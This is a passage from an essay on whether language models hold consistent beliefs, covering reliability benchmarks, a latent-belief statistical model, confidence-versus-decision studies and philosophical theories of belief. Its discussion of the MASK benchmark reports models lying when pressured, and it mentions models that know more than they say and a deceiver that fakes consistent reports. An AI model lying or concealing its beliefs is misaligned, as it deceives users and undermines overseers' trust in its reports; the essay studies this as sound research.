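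They say their results need not mean that models have no genuine understanding of other minds. But they think it is fair to credit a model with such understanding only if it does equally well on true and false beliefs. This seems too strict. Adults also find the true-belief stories somewhat harder, and the word "thinks" affects people's answers in similar ways, though less. However, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) found that none of the 41 open models it tested could fully account for people's sensitivity to what a character knows.

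Further training in reasoning made the models more dependent on the verb. However, the test compared the probabilities the models gave to two words directly after the story, so they had no chance to think before answering. They might do better if they could think first, as they do with facts.

### Right once or right every time?

Current models are much better at simple problems but still make mistakes. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 current models on 544 prompts that most people can answer. One shows a picture of several coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

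The five best models answered between 96 and 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. Given four tries at each prompt, they solved every prompt in every family at least once. But when a model had to answer all four prompts in a family correctly on all four tries, 16 correct answers in total, these five succeeded on only 85.8 percent of families on average, and the best of them on 92.4 percent. Kelly and colleagues ask whether models fail such tasks because they lack the ability or because they don't use it consistently.

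The figure for at least one success clearly overstates competence. A model with a 50 percent chance of being right on each try will succeed at least once in four tries 94 percent of the time (1 − 0.5⁴).

The other two figures are more informative together than alone. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its errors were random slips, equally likely on any prompt, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 percent of the time (0.97¹⁶). The best models do far better than this, so their errors must be concentrated in a few families.

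We can estimate how concentrated the errors are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models. It was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). If its errors all fall in the 7.6 percent of families (about ten) that it doesn't answer perfectly, it gets around 29 percent of the answers in those families wrong (2.2 / 7.6). This estimate is rough because the errors may be spread over more families. Astra seems to have a reliable ability to solve more than 120 families and a partial ability to solve the rest.

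So neither the 98 percent nor the 92 percent measures Astra's competence as a whole. The higher figure averages over tasks it can do and tasks it can do only sometimes. The lower one counts a family with one wrong answer in 16 the same as a family with ten. It is better to look at each kind of task separately and check whether the errors return when the model tries again. Taking the most common of several answers should fix occasional slips, and doesn't require knowing the right answer. It won't help if the model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, and those errors can't be excused as bad luck.

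Only 316 of the 544 prompts include an image (Rojas 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*), but mistakes in visual perception account for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Misjudging positions, directions or paths accounts for 31 percent of all errors and miscounting objects for 23 percent. More thinking helped much less with images than with text. This suggests that many errors on text prompts come from too little computation, while many errors on images occur because the model never extracted the information it needed to reason correctly.

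Whether poor perception excuses a wrong answer depends on which ability is being tested. If a model misses the faint steam above one mug and reports five mugs without steam when there are four, it may still have counted correctly. We learn little from this mistake about whether it can count, but a lot about whether it can see what is in a picture. Kelly and colleagues tried to write each question to test a single ability, and the mug question is meant to test counting objects in an image, which includes seeing them.

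Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8 percent on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores. Nobody concludes from this that the raters cannot count mugs or read a sign. They presumably misread a question or looked too quickly. But the prompts are not a fair sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results therefore show where models are weak rather than how often they fail at simple things.

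## Can one belief be recovered from answers that conflict?

A researcher who gets conflicting answers from a model can decline to attribute any belief to it, or look for a single belief that would explain all the answers, including the ones that seem to contradict it. Researchers who test whether models lie have good reason to decline, because if they are wrong about what the model believes, they could count an honest error as a lie.

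### Conflicting answers as no belief

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured 30 language models to say false things and compared the models' statements with their beliefs. The paper defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true.

One of their propositions is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. This is true, since the rate was 11.4 percent. Suppose a model writes a press release that puts the rate at 4 percent. If the model believes the rate was about 11 percent, it is lying. If it believes the rate was 4 percent, it is honest but mistaken. If it has no view and made the number up, it hasn't contradicted any belief, so the statement is not a lie on this definition. The press release is the same in all three cases, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

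To get this evidence, Ren and colleagues ask the model about the proposition three times in a neutral prompt. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model extracts the position in each response. If the positions differ, or the model answers that it doesn't know, the researchers record "no belief", and none of the model's answers about that proposition under pressure count as lies.

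This rule is strict. A model that gives one answer nine times out of ten would give the same answer to five independent questions only 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵). A model that answered at random would pass about 6 percent of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). Real answers are probably not independent, so the first figure should be higher. But the rule still discards some weak beliefs, and some strong ones that the model failed to express because a question was awkward.

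A model's lying score also depends on how often it has a consistent belief to lie about. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (13.1 percent of cases against 26.6 percent), but it was also explicitly honest less often (13.9 percent against 47.6 percent). In the remaining 73 percent of cases, the small model avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases with no consistent belief, larger models still tended to lie more, although the correlation was weaker.

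The comparison also assumes that the model keeps its belief under pressure, as premise 4 of the performance explanation requires. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that offer new evidence because these might change the model's belief. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with their labels 83.6 percent of the time.

The rule is suitable for deciding whether to accuse a model of lying, but it does not distinguish a model that answers "above 5 percent" four times out of five from one that has no belief about the figure. To tell them apart, we need a way to learn from conflicting answers.

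### Sixteen questions about one case

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from several responses it is supposed to explain. Psychologists similarly estimate how anxious a person is from a questionnaire. No single answer determines the estimate, and a few odd ones do not ruin it.

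They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

- In the medical domain, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
- In the social domain, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether a particular player is one.
- In the scientific domain, it reads a description of a survey experiment and judges which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

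The model answered 16 prompts for each case. One asked for a numerical probability, and two asked it to choose from five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of those 13 gave no further guidance. The other 12 came in groups of three, and the prompts in each group presented the same choice in different words.

In one group, the three prompts work as follows for a patient whose probability of kidney disease the model puts at p.

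1. The first prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability is at least 33.3 percent.
2. The second offers a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. The expected gain is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above 1/3.
3. The third says that missing a case costs twice as much as a false alarm. Not screening costs 2p on average and screening costs 1 − p, so screening is cheaper when p is above 1/3.

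If p is 0.4, the patient is above the threshold, the bet is worth 0.2 points on average, and screening costs 0.6 against 0.8 for not screening, so the model should say yes to all three. The other groups use thresholds of 20, 10 and 5 percent, with matching bets and costs. A bet that wins r points or loses 1 is worth taking when p is above 1/(r + 1).

### From a degree of belief to an answer

Smolin and Wilder assume that the model has a degree of belief z in each case, between 0 and 1, and that all 16 responses depend on it. Once z is fixed, the responses have nothing else in common. For a yes-or-no question j, the probability of a yes follows a rising logistic curve:

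logit P(yes to question j, given z) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j > 0

Here logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 to run from minus infinity to infinity. A higher α_j makes a yes more likely at every level of belief, and a higher β_j makes the curve steeper. The model says yes half the time when z equals the threshold t_j, where logit(t_j) = −α_j / β_j. Smolin and Wilder estimate this threshold from the model's choices, so it can differ from the threshold in the prompt.

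For example, suppose a model accepts a certain bet half the time when z is 0.65. When z is 0.55, it accepts the bet 22 percent of the time if the slope β_j is 3, but only 1.5 percent of the time if the slope is 10, which is close to following a fixed rule.

When the prompt asks for a probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's numbers average out to z. This assumption puts z on the ordinary probability scale. Without it, z could be any quantity that goes up and down with the answers.

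To test the approach, they estimate the curves from one set of cases. For each new case, they then estimate z from some of the responses and predict the rest. One version predicts the 13 decisions from the answers to the three likelihood questions, and the other does the reverse.

They score the predictions by concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases with different responses that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for about 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their responses. The strongest models came close to saying yes above a fixed level of belief and no below it. Weaker models scored much lower, and their curves rose weakly and unevenly.

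The scores may be too high for some of the weaker models. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which they could read all 16 responses in the required format. They kept every case for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, but only 63 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If models also reason less coherently when they get the format wrong, a single belief would have fitted the discarded cases worst.

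A harder test is to predict answers to a kind of prompt that was not used to estimate the curves. Smolin and Wilder used one curve for all the prompts in the groups of three, inserted the threshold that each prompt implies, and predicted choices in a new wording, a new domain, or both. For the most capable models, these predictions still accounted for about 60 to 80 percent of the variation. The predictions were considerably worse for weaker models, because these models do not apply the thresholds that the prompts give them.

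### Different choices from the same belief

A model can give incompatible answers to the three versions of a question and still track a single z. For example, a weak model's actual thresholds might be 0.25 when the prompt states a threshold, 0.45 when it states costs and 0.65 when it offers a bet, even though all three prompts imply a threshold of 1/3. The table shows what this hypothetical model would choose if its curves were very steep.

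| Degree of belief z | Stated threshold | Stated costs | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | no | no | no |
| 0.35 | yes | no | no |
| 0.55 | yes | yes | no |
| 0.75 | yes | yes | yes |

The model contradicts itself on two of the four patients, but its choices follow an order. If it accepts the bet on a patient, it also chooses to screen that patient under the stated threshold, and it accepts the bet on every patient with a higher z. Only four of the eight possible combinations of answers appear.

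Someone who knows the three thresholds learns more from the conflicting answers than from the matching ones. "Yes, yes, no" places z between 0.45 and 0.65. If the model had followed the instructions, its three answers would always agree and would show only whether z is above or below one third.

Smolin and Wilder found patterns like this in the weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes to a bet than to an equivalent prompt without one. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, since a risk-averse person might also hesitate to bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the thresholds in the prompts. The strongest models mostly did not show framing effects, which are differences due only to how the prompt presents the choice.

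The fitted threshold makes a performance explanation specific. In the invented example, the auxiliary factor is the bet, which raises the threshold from about 0.33 to 0.65. Because this estimate comes from hundreds of other patients, it can be used to make a prediction about the next patient, and that prediction could be wrong.

The same idea could apply to the question of which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Researchers would use many other bands to estimate how strongly a model must hold such a fact before it can name the band when given the venue. They would then check whether its other answers about Oasis put its belief below that level. Smolin and Wilder studied only decisions about uncertain yes-or-no questions, so their results don't show how well this would work for recalling names.

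### How one number could explain anything

Smolin and Wilder warn that if the curves can take any shape, a single number can encode arbitrary behavior. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions allow 8,192 (2¹³) combinations of answers. One could divide the range from 0 to 1 into 8,192 intervals, assign a combination to each, and let every curve jump up and down to match. Some value of z would then fit whatever the model did, even if its answers had nothing to do with kidney disease.

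The restrictions on the curves remove most of this freedom. Each curve has to rise with z, so a stronger belief can never make a yes less likely. If the curves were perfectly steep, 13 thresholds would divide the range into at most 14 intervals, and each interval would allow only one of the 8,192 combinations. Real curves are less steep and allow other combinations, but they make many of them improbable. Each curve also has only two adjustable numbers, which must be the same for all patients, and the test is to predict responses that were not used to estimate z.

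Smolin and Wilder also checked whether the restrictions were too tight. They let the curves take more flexible shapes, as long as they kept rising, and in another version gave each case two hidden numbers. The predictions were nearly identical across all 27 combinations of model and domain. If the models' answers had depended on two separate judgments, such as how likely the disease is and how worrying it would be, a second number should have improved the predictions.

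The thresholds are still partly free, so the method can fit a model that is always too reluctant to bet, no matter how reluctant it is. A good fit therefore does not show that the model follows instructions, but it does rule out a model whose reluctance changes unpredictably from patient to patient. How much a good fit tells us about belief, rather than about regular behavior, is a philosophical question.

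The approach can also score well across all patients while doing poorly on some of them. Some patients are 70 and have diabetes, and others are 25 and healthy. Even a program that only counted risk factors would presumably give related answers to all 16 prompts, and a single number per patient would predict them fairly well. The approach is most useful for borderline patients, where the answers are most likely to conflict, but an average score over all patients does not measure how well it works on them.

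### Beliefs that change with the thinking

The prompts asked the models to reason before answering, so each of the 16 answers followed different reasoning. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had a model write five separate pieces of reasoning without asking it for a probability. They then had it continue each piece five times and give a probability. This produced 750 answers per domain from each of two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

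About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case came from differences in the thinking it wrote before answering. For example, it might focus on a Werewolf player's silence in one conversation and on her vote in another, and so reach different conclusions about her. The rest of the variation came from sampling after the thinking was complete.

This is evidence that the thinking changes the belief, which counts against premise 4 in these cases. When two such conversations end in conflicting decisions, the model may have correctly expressed the belief it held in each, so it would be wrong to assume that one conversation blocked a belief expressed in the other. The same could happen when Ren and colleagues ask a neutral question three times. Their rule would then record no belief, even though a model that thinks before answering might hold a definite belief in each conversation.

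The conversations still have a lot in common. Smolin and Wilder predicted some responses from others that followed the same thinking, and then from responses that followed different thinking about the same case. Predictions from the same thinking were generally better, sometimes by a lot, but predictions from different thinking usually still had some success. So part of the belief seems to come from the weights and the case, and part from the particular conversation.

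"Half the variation" is a proportion, so it doesn't show how large the variation was. If all the answers for a patient lay between 10 and 14 percent, half of that spread would hardly matter to any decision. The two models were also not the strongest in the study, so the share may differ for models that reason more reliably.

### Decisions that reveal more than the stated probability

Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single stated probability recovers over 90 percent of the predictive success of the full set of responses. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), including Wilder, gave stated probabilities a harder test and found them incomplete.

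They gave four models (GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout) four kinds of medical case. In one conversation they asked for a probability, and in another for a diagnosis, which the model could decline to give. If the stated probability sums up all the model's information about the patient, the diagnosis should add no information about who is ill.

A model may give many patients the same 30 percent chance of heart disease but diagnose only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions must reflect something that the 30 percent left out. Yamin and colleagues call this the case of an agent that knows more than it says.

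All 16 combinations of model and medical dataset failed this test, but some failed by much more than others. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15 percent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5 to 6 percent for each of the other three models. For two of those three, the margin of error included zero improvement.

Hidden knowledge could explain a failed test, but Smolin and Wilder's model suggests a simpler explanation. If the stated probability and the diagnosis are both imprecise expressions of the same z, the diagnosis will add information about the patient, just as a second reading from an imprecise thermometer adds to the first. A failed test therefore does not show that the language model has two beliefs or is hiding knowledge. Smolin and Wilder repeated the test with z in place of the stated probability and found only small violations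 in highly capable models. That version was easier to pass because they had estimated z from all 16 responses, including the decision they were testing.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model that states a higher probability of illness shifts toward choices that make more sense if the patient is ill. This test does not require knowing how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in the right direction. In six, the results were compatible with no shift between some levels of probability, and in one, Llama 4 Scout on children with fever, choices shifted in the wrong direction.

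A model that passes both tests may still not hold the belief. Yamin and colleagues prove that such a model behaves exactly like some roughly rational agent who holds it, at least on the cases tested. But a sophisticated deceiver could also arrange its reports and choices to match.

They also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with one another. A patient's chance of illness should equal the average of the chances with and without a given finding, weighted by how likely the finding is. The models usually broke this rule by a much larger margin than a statistical program trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not necessarily do well on this check. So a probability can be a good guide to what a model will choose even if it is inconsistent with the model's other probabilities.

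### Betting against a forecast

The strongest evidence against a single belief comes from experiments in which models appear to act against their stated confidence. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. They then told each model the odds on a prediction market and asked it to bet.

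A sensible bettor compares her own probability with the market's. If she thinks an event has a 60 percent chance and the market price implies 80 percent, she should bet against it, even though she thinks it will probably happen. In every version of the experiment, each model's bets were consistent with this comparison at most 79 percent of the time. Several strong models, including those in the GPT series, bet inconsistently with it more than half the time.

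The models could have learned something from the market price, but that would not justify betting on the wrong side. A bettor who gives an event a 60 percent chance and sees a market price implying 80 percent might raise the estimate to 70 percent, but should still bet against the event. Moving part of the way toward the market price calls for a smaller bet on the same side.

Pal and colleagues first used a fair coin to check that the models could place a bet. With the market at 25 or 75 percent for heads, all but one of the models always chose the right side. But this test cannot detect a model that simply bets on the likelier outcome, because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. Such a model would pass the coin test and then bet on the event in the example above. The instruction to bet in line with one's beliefs might even encourage this strategy. Some of the failures may therefore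 be execution failures.

The direction of the models' bets also stayed much the same when Pal and colleagues changed the goal the models were supposed to maximize, with a correlation of around 90 percent. So the bets seem to depend on something consistent that the models' stated confidence doesn't capture.

In their second experiment, which does not require an understanding of bets, models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. Pal and colleagues assumed only that a model should search more often when its confidence is lower, not that it should search below a particular threshold. Lower confidence was generally correlated with more searching, but only moderately, and the correlation was close to zero for two smaller models with some ways of measuring confidence. Differences between the models' thresholds cannot explain these results, since the test allows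 any threshold.

In the third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models had only a moderate tendency to keep their more confident answers, and GPT-4o did this better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to state their confidence after the first answer made them more consistent.

Pal and colleagues consider two explanations. Their confidence measures may miss the belief that guides the model's actions, or the model may have no fixed confidence at all. They think both are probably true to some extent. Smolin and Wilder's results favor the first explanation for the strongest recent models, whose decisions fit a single z well. For weaker models, Smolin and Wilder found a weak and noisy link between z and the choices. All the models in the betting study are now more than a year old, so its low scores may not apply to current ones.

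Other studies also differ on how well decisions follow confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often state useful levels of confidence but mostly fail to act on them when wrong answers carry a penalty. If a right answer wins 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 90 percent sure. The models kept answering anyway, and would have done much better under a rule that used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain. Since the models had stated their confidence, the failure lies in using that information.

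By contrast, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that the beliefs models stated while choosing experiments correlated well with their choices.

### Answers before and after new evidence

So far, z has stood for the model's belief about a case whose facts stay the same. Answers can also conflict when the evidence changes. A model might answer that a patient has a 20 percent chance of kidney disease, and that a positive test is three times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of 1 to 4 by three, giving 3 to 4, or about 43 percent. If the model answers 60 percent after learning that the test was positive, its three answers are inconsistent.

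Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measure how far models' updates depart from Bayes' rule. Some methods of incorporating evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate, so correct calculations from them carry the errors forward.

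This makes it hard to decide which answer expresses the belief, because consistency alone does not show which of the three answers to give up. The model's real view may be the calculated 43 percent, which follows from its other answers, and the 60 percent may be a slip. But if direct answers like the 60 percent are often more useful, the slip may instead be the claim that a positive test is three times as likely.

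Measurements inside the network can sometimes help. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studied games with hidden information and compared the beliefs that models stated with beliefs read from their internal activity. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule for updating on new evidence much more closely than the stated ones did, as one would expect if the models lost something in putting a belief into words. But both kinds of belief followed the rule less closely as the games went on, so trouble with expression can explain only part of the failure in later rounds.

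## Must a believer be consistent?

A model's stated beliefs can differ from the ones researchers read from its internal activity. Which ones it really holds depends on what a belief is. Philosophers have three main accounts of belief, and the performance explanation amounts to a different claim under each.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a representation of it stored in the mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reports that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who defends a rival account, thinks this is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind. On this view, a performance error happens when the system has the representation stored but fails to retrieve it, much as a library can own a book that nobody can find because it was misshelved. A believer can therefore give conflicting answers, and could even store two contradictory representations and retrieve them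 on different occasions.

### Excuses and in-between beliefs

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the example of believing that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes this will say so if a friend asks, look in the fridge when she wants a beer, and feel surprised if she finds none. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster of dispositions a stereotype. A person has the belief if she matches the stereotype closely enough, and how closely she must match it depends on why we are asking.

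Some failures to match don't count against the belief. Joe may know there is beer in his fridge but not tell a guest because he is stingy, or because speaking would set off a bomb. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions. The failure is contained in these cases, because once the guest leaves or someone removes the bomb, Joe behaves like anyone else who knows about the beer. But if he denies having any when he isn't lying, hasn't misunderstood the question and is under no outside pressure, we would expect him to go wrong in other ways too, and conclude that he doesn't realize the beer is there. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone can turn containment into an exact rule.

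For a dispositionalist, then, calling a wrong answer a performance error means treating it as an excused exception to a pattern of dispositions. The model keeps the belief if the rest of the pattern holds. A model that fails every reverse question about Oasis is harder to excuse, because those are about half of the simple questions anyone could ask about the fact.

In many cases, a person neither clearly believes something nor clearly fails to believe it. Schwitzgebel gives the example of Geraldine, whose teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to a friend over lunch, but she is suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. Schwitzgebel describes her as in between believing and not believing, which he distinguishes from being 60 percent sure. Someone who is 60 percent sure would hedge on every occasion, while Geraldine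 is confident of opposite things at different times. Once we know how she reacts in each situation, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

Schwitzgebel's example of forgetting is closer to the results on encoded facts. He could once recite his old phone number, later needed a prompt, and expected that he would eventually only be able to pick it out of a list. Some models likewise fail a question but can answer it after thinking or pick out the answer from four options. His account suggests that we should report which of these a model can do instead of asking whether it knows the fact. Representationalists will object that this leaves out the cause of the pattern, which is what they mean by a belief. *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023) notes that Schwitzgebel calls his account superficial and theirs deep. He can still look for the cause of a wrong answer,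 but he would not call that cause the belief.

His original account gives a central role to conscious feelings, such as surprise at an empty fridge, which a language model may not have. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites a version he later proposed for language models, which leaves out conscious experience. Its behavioral requirement is that the model consistently output the proposition, or something similar, when asked about it directly. By that standard, conflicting answers to direct questions count against the belief by definition, so they can rarely be explained as performance errors.

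### Can we describe someone who contradicts herself?

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs make the best sense of its behavior as a whole. In a recent version that Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Other versions add conditions, partly to avoid crediting thermometers with beliefs. On all these versions, calling a wrong answer a slip means the best overall interpretation treats it as an exception. Smolin and Wilder's single degree of belief is a numerical interpretation of this kind.

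Making sense of behavior seems to require some consistency. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that we cannot interpret a speaker unless we assume that most of her beliefs are true and fit together, as Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. Daniel Dennett went further. In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, Stich (1985) reconstructs his argument roughly as follows.

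1. To attribute beliefs to someone is to treat her as fully rational.
2. Suppose she makes two sincere statements that contradict each other.
3. If we insist that she is rational, we have to conclude that she doesn't mean what she is saying, and so override her own word.
4. If we take her at her word, we attribute an irrational set of beliefs to her, which step 1 rules out.
5. So there is no stable description of what she believes.

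On this view, no experiment could show that people reason irrationally, because a system that did would have no beliefs. Stich was defending psychologists whose experiments seemed to show such irrationality against philosophers such as Dennett and L. Jonathan Cohen, who thought the psychologists had misinterpreted their results.

Stich rejects step 1 because we often describe people as having inconsistent or irrational beliefs, and these descriptions make sense. In one experiment, participants saw four cards, each with one half covered. They had to choose which halves to uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Only 5 of 128 university students chose correctly. Most overlooked a card that showed no circle on the right, although a circle on its left would break the rule. Some then uncovered that card, saw that it broke the rule, and still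 insisted they had not needed to look at it. Stich thinks we can coherently say that these people understood the question but had a false belief about which cards mattered.

He proposes that when we attribute beliefs to someone, we assume that she is similar to us in relevant ways, not that she is perfectly rational. An error therefore undermines our description of her beliefs only if we can't imagine making it ourselves. This also explains why a blatant contradiction is strong evidence that we have misunderstood someone, a fact that Dennett used to support his own view.

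Stich's reply seems right about people, and it weakens one motive for performance explanations. If believers had to be consistent, crediting a model with beliefs would require explaining away its contradictions. But if inconsistent beliefs are possible, a model that gives conflicting answers may believe both, or believe one in some contexts and the other elsewhere.

### Errors that no person would make

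Some machine errors seem to fail Stich's test. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon about to operate on his injured son says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son!" The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* reports that models gave this answer even when the riddle stated that the mother, not the father, had died, or that the surgeon was a man.

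It is hard to imagine naming a dead woman as the surgeon. But when researchers ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people readily answer two, although it was Noah who built the Ark. *Deflating Deflationism* suggests that the two mistakes have a similar cause, in that a familiar question brings up a learned answer too quickly. Whether the model's error passes the test therefore depends on whether we describe it as naming a dead woman as the surgeon or as answering a familiar question without noticing that someone had changed it, which most of us have done. Stich admits that his account needs much more detail, and how to describe an error is one of the points that needs it.

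What we can imagine also changes as we learn more. Models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry", which seems bizarre until we learn that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry". Someone who had only heard the word could easily make the same mistake. But learning about tokens changes us and not the model, so it would be odd if the model gained beliefs as a result. Stich's test is more plausible as an account of when we find it natural to talk of beliefs than of which systems have them.

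The philosopher David Lewis proposed a more generous standard, quoted by Herrmann and Levinstein, that we should attribute to someone the errors we would have made if our evidence and training had been like hers. By this standard, the reversal curse might not rule out belief, since a person who had learned everything by predicting the next word might also be unable to recall facts in reverse. But it is so hard to know what such a person would do that we could excuse almost any error this way.

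I would conclude less from a strange error by a person than from one by a model. If a tired speaker asks for "a tup of kea", we know from long experience what else to expect of them. If a model makes an error that no person would make, we can't infer its other abilities from what we know about people, so we have to test each one.

### From fragile success to a missing ability

Many critics of language models conclude from failures like these that the models lack an ability. *Deflating Deflationism* calls this the robustness strategy and compares it to a tutor's reasoning about a student who does well on the tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's. The inference has three steps.

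1. If a model has an ability, it should succeed at every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

Taken literally, step 1 implies that people lack most of the abilities we credit them with. Participants in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments judged that a man was more likely to be a Republican lawyer than to be a lawyer, which is impossible, but nobody concludes that people cannot reason about probability. *Deflating Deflationism* uses human biases in this way to show that a systematic failure need not mean that an ability is missing. The comparison with models is limited, because we have seen people succeed in many other situations. If a model succeeds only on the well-known version of a puzzle, there may be no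 other successes to weigh against its failure.

The paper raises two other problems. First, critics often reword a puzzle in case the model has memorized the original, but nobody knows how different the new version must be to count as new, and familiar wording helps people too. Second, it is unclear how much of the human pattern should count as part of an ability. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of belief, a model without it has no beliefs. On a very undemanding account, even a chess computer has them.

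These replies work best if beliefs and abilities are inner states. A failure is then only evidence that the state is missing, and a better explanation of the failure removes the reason for doubt. For a dispositionalist, however, failing across a wide range of tasks is part of lacking the ability. Explaining why the model fails would not show that it has the ability unless the failures also turned out to be confined to a narrow range.

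### Does a model have any duty to be consistent?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) asks whether a model that contradicts itself has done anything wrong. It contrasts a person, who can be irrational for holding contradictory beliefs, with a toaster, to which standards of rationality do not apply.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that base models generally have no beliefs, even if they represent the world, because beliefs aim at truth. If you falsely believe that you are the head chef at a French restaurant, your belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining it. A base model's internal states serve to help predict text, so a false representation isn't defective if it improves the predictions. We also shouldn't expect base models to be consistent, because they learn from text that contains many contradictions, whereas people learn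 from a world that contains none.

If developers train a model by rewarding truthful answers, its internal states acquire the new aim of being true, and may then count as beliefs. Consistency becomes a requirement because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the connection to truth is indirect, because human raters reward what they believe to be true.

They extend the argument to degrees of belief, which they define from the probabilities of a model's answers:

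cr(p) = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

cr(p) is how strongly the model believes p. P(assent) is the total probability of all the ways the model could answer yes when asked whether p is true, and P(dissent) is the same for no. If these are 0.45 and 0.15, and the rest goes to evasive answers, cr(p) is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. The definition assumes that the model answers sincerely.

Suppose the same model believes the opposite of p to degree 0.45. The two numbers add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The usual measure of inaccuracy takes the distance of each degree of belief from the truth (1 if true, 0 if false), squares it and adds up the results. Lowering both numbers by 0.1, to 0.65 and 0.35, makes the model more accurate whether or not p is true:

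| | Inaccuracy of 0.75 and 0.45 | Inaccuracy of 0.65 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| p is true | 0.265 | 0.245 |
| p is false | 0.865 | 0.845 |

The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that something similar holds for any degrees of belief that break the rules of probability. A system that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to follow the rules.

An inconsistent answer may therefore come from the model doing what pretraining rewarded, with nothing blocking a belief. If some web pages said that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and others named a different club, a good predictor of text would sometimes produce each. Hofweber and colleagues say this is hard to tell apart from irrationality in current models, which have been through both kinds of training. Researchers can find out by training a model on text whose inconsistency they control. Hofweber and colleagues report early results from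 such an experiment, in which the model's probabilities tracked how inconsistent its training text was.

Their view also implies that a base model and a post-trained model could give the same answers to every question about Oasis, yet only the post-trained one would believe anything. Dispositionalists would reject this implication.

### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the network because the usual methods of finding out what people believe work poorly on models. Economists can pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts, for example, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. So Herrmann and Levinstein ask whether a network marks claims internally as true or false, and set four standards for such a representation:

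- **Accuracy:** it should mostly mark true claims as true, at least on settled questions that the model has had a chance to learn about.
- **Coherence:** it should treat a claim and its negation as opposites, give the same verdict on different wordings of a claim, and also work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French."
- **Uniformity:** it should work the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
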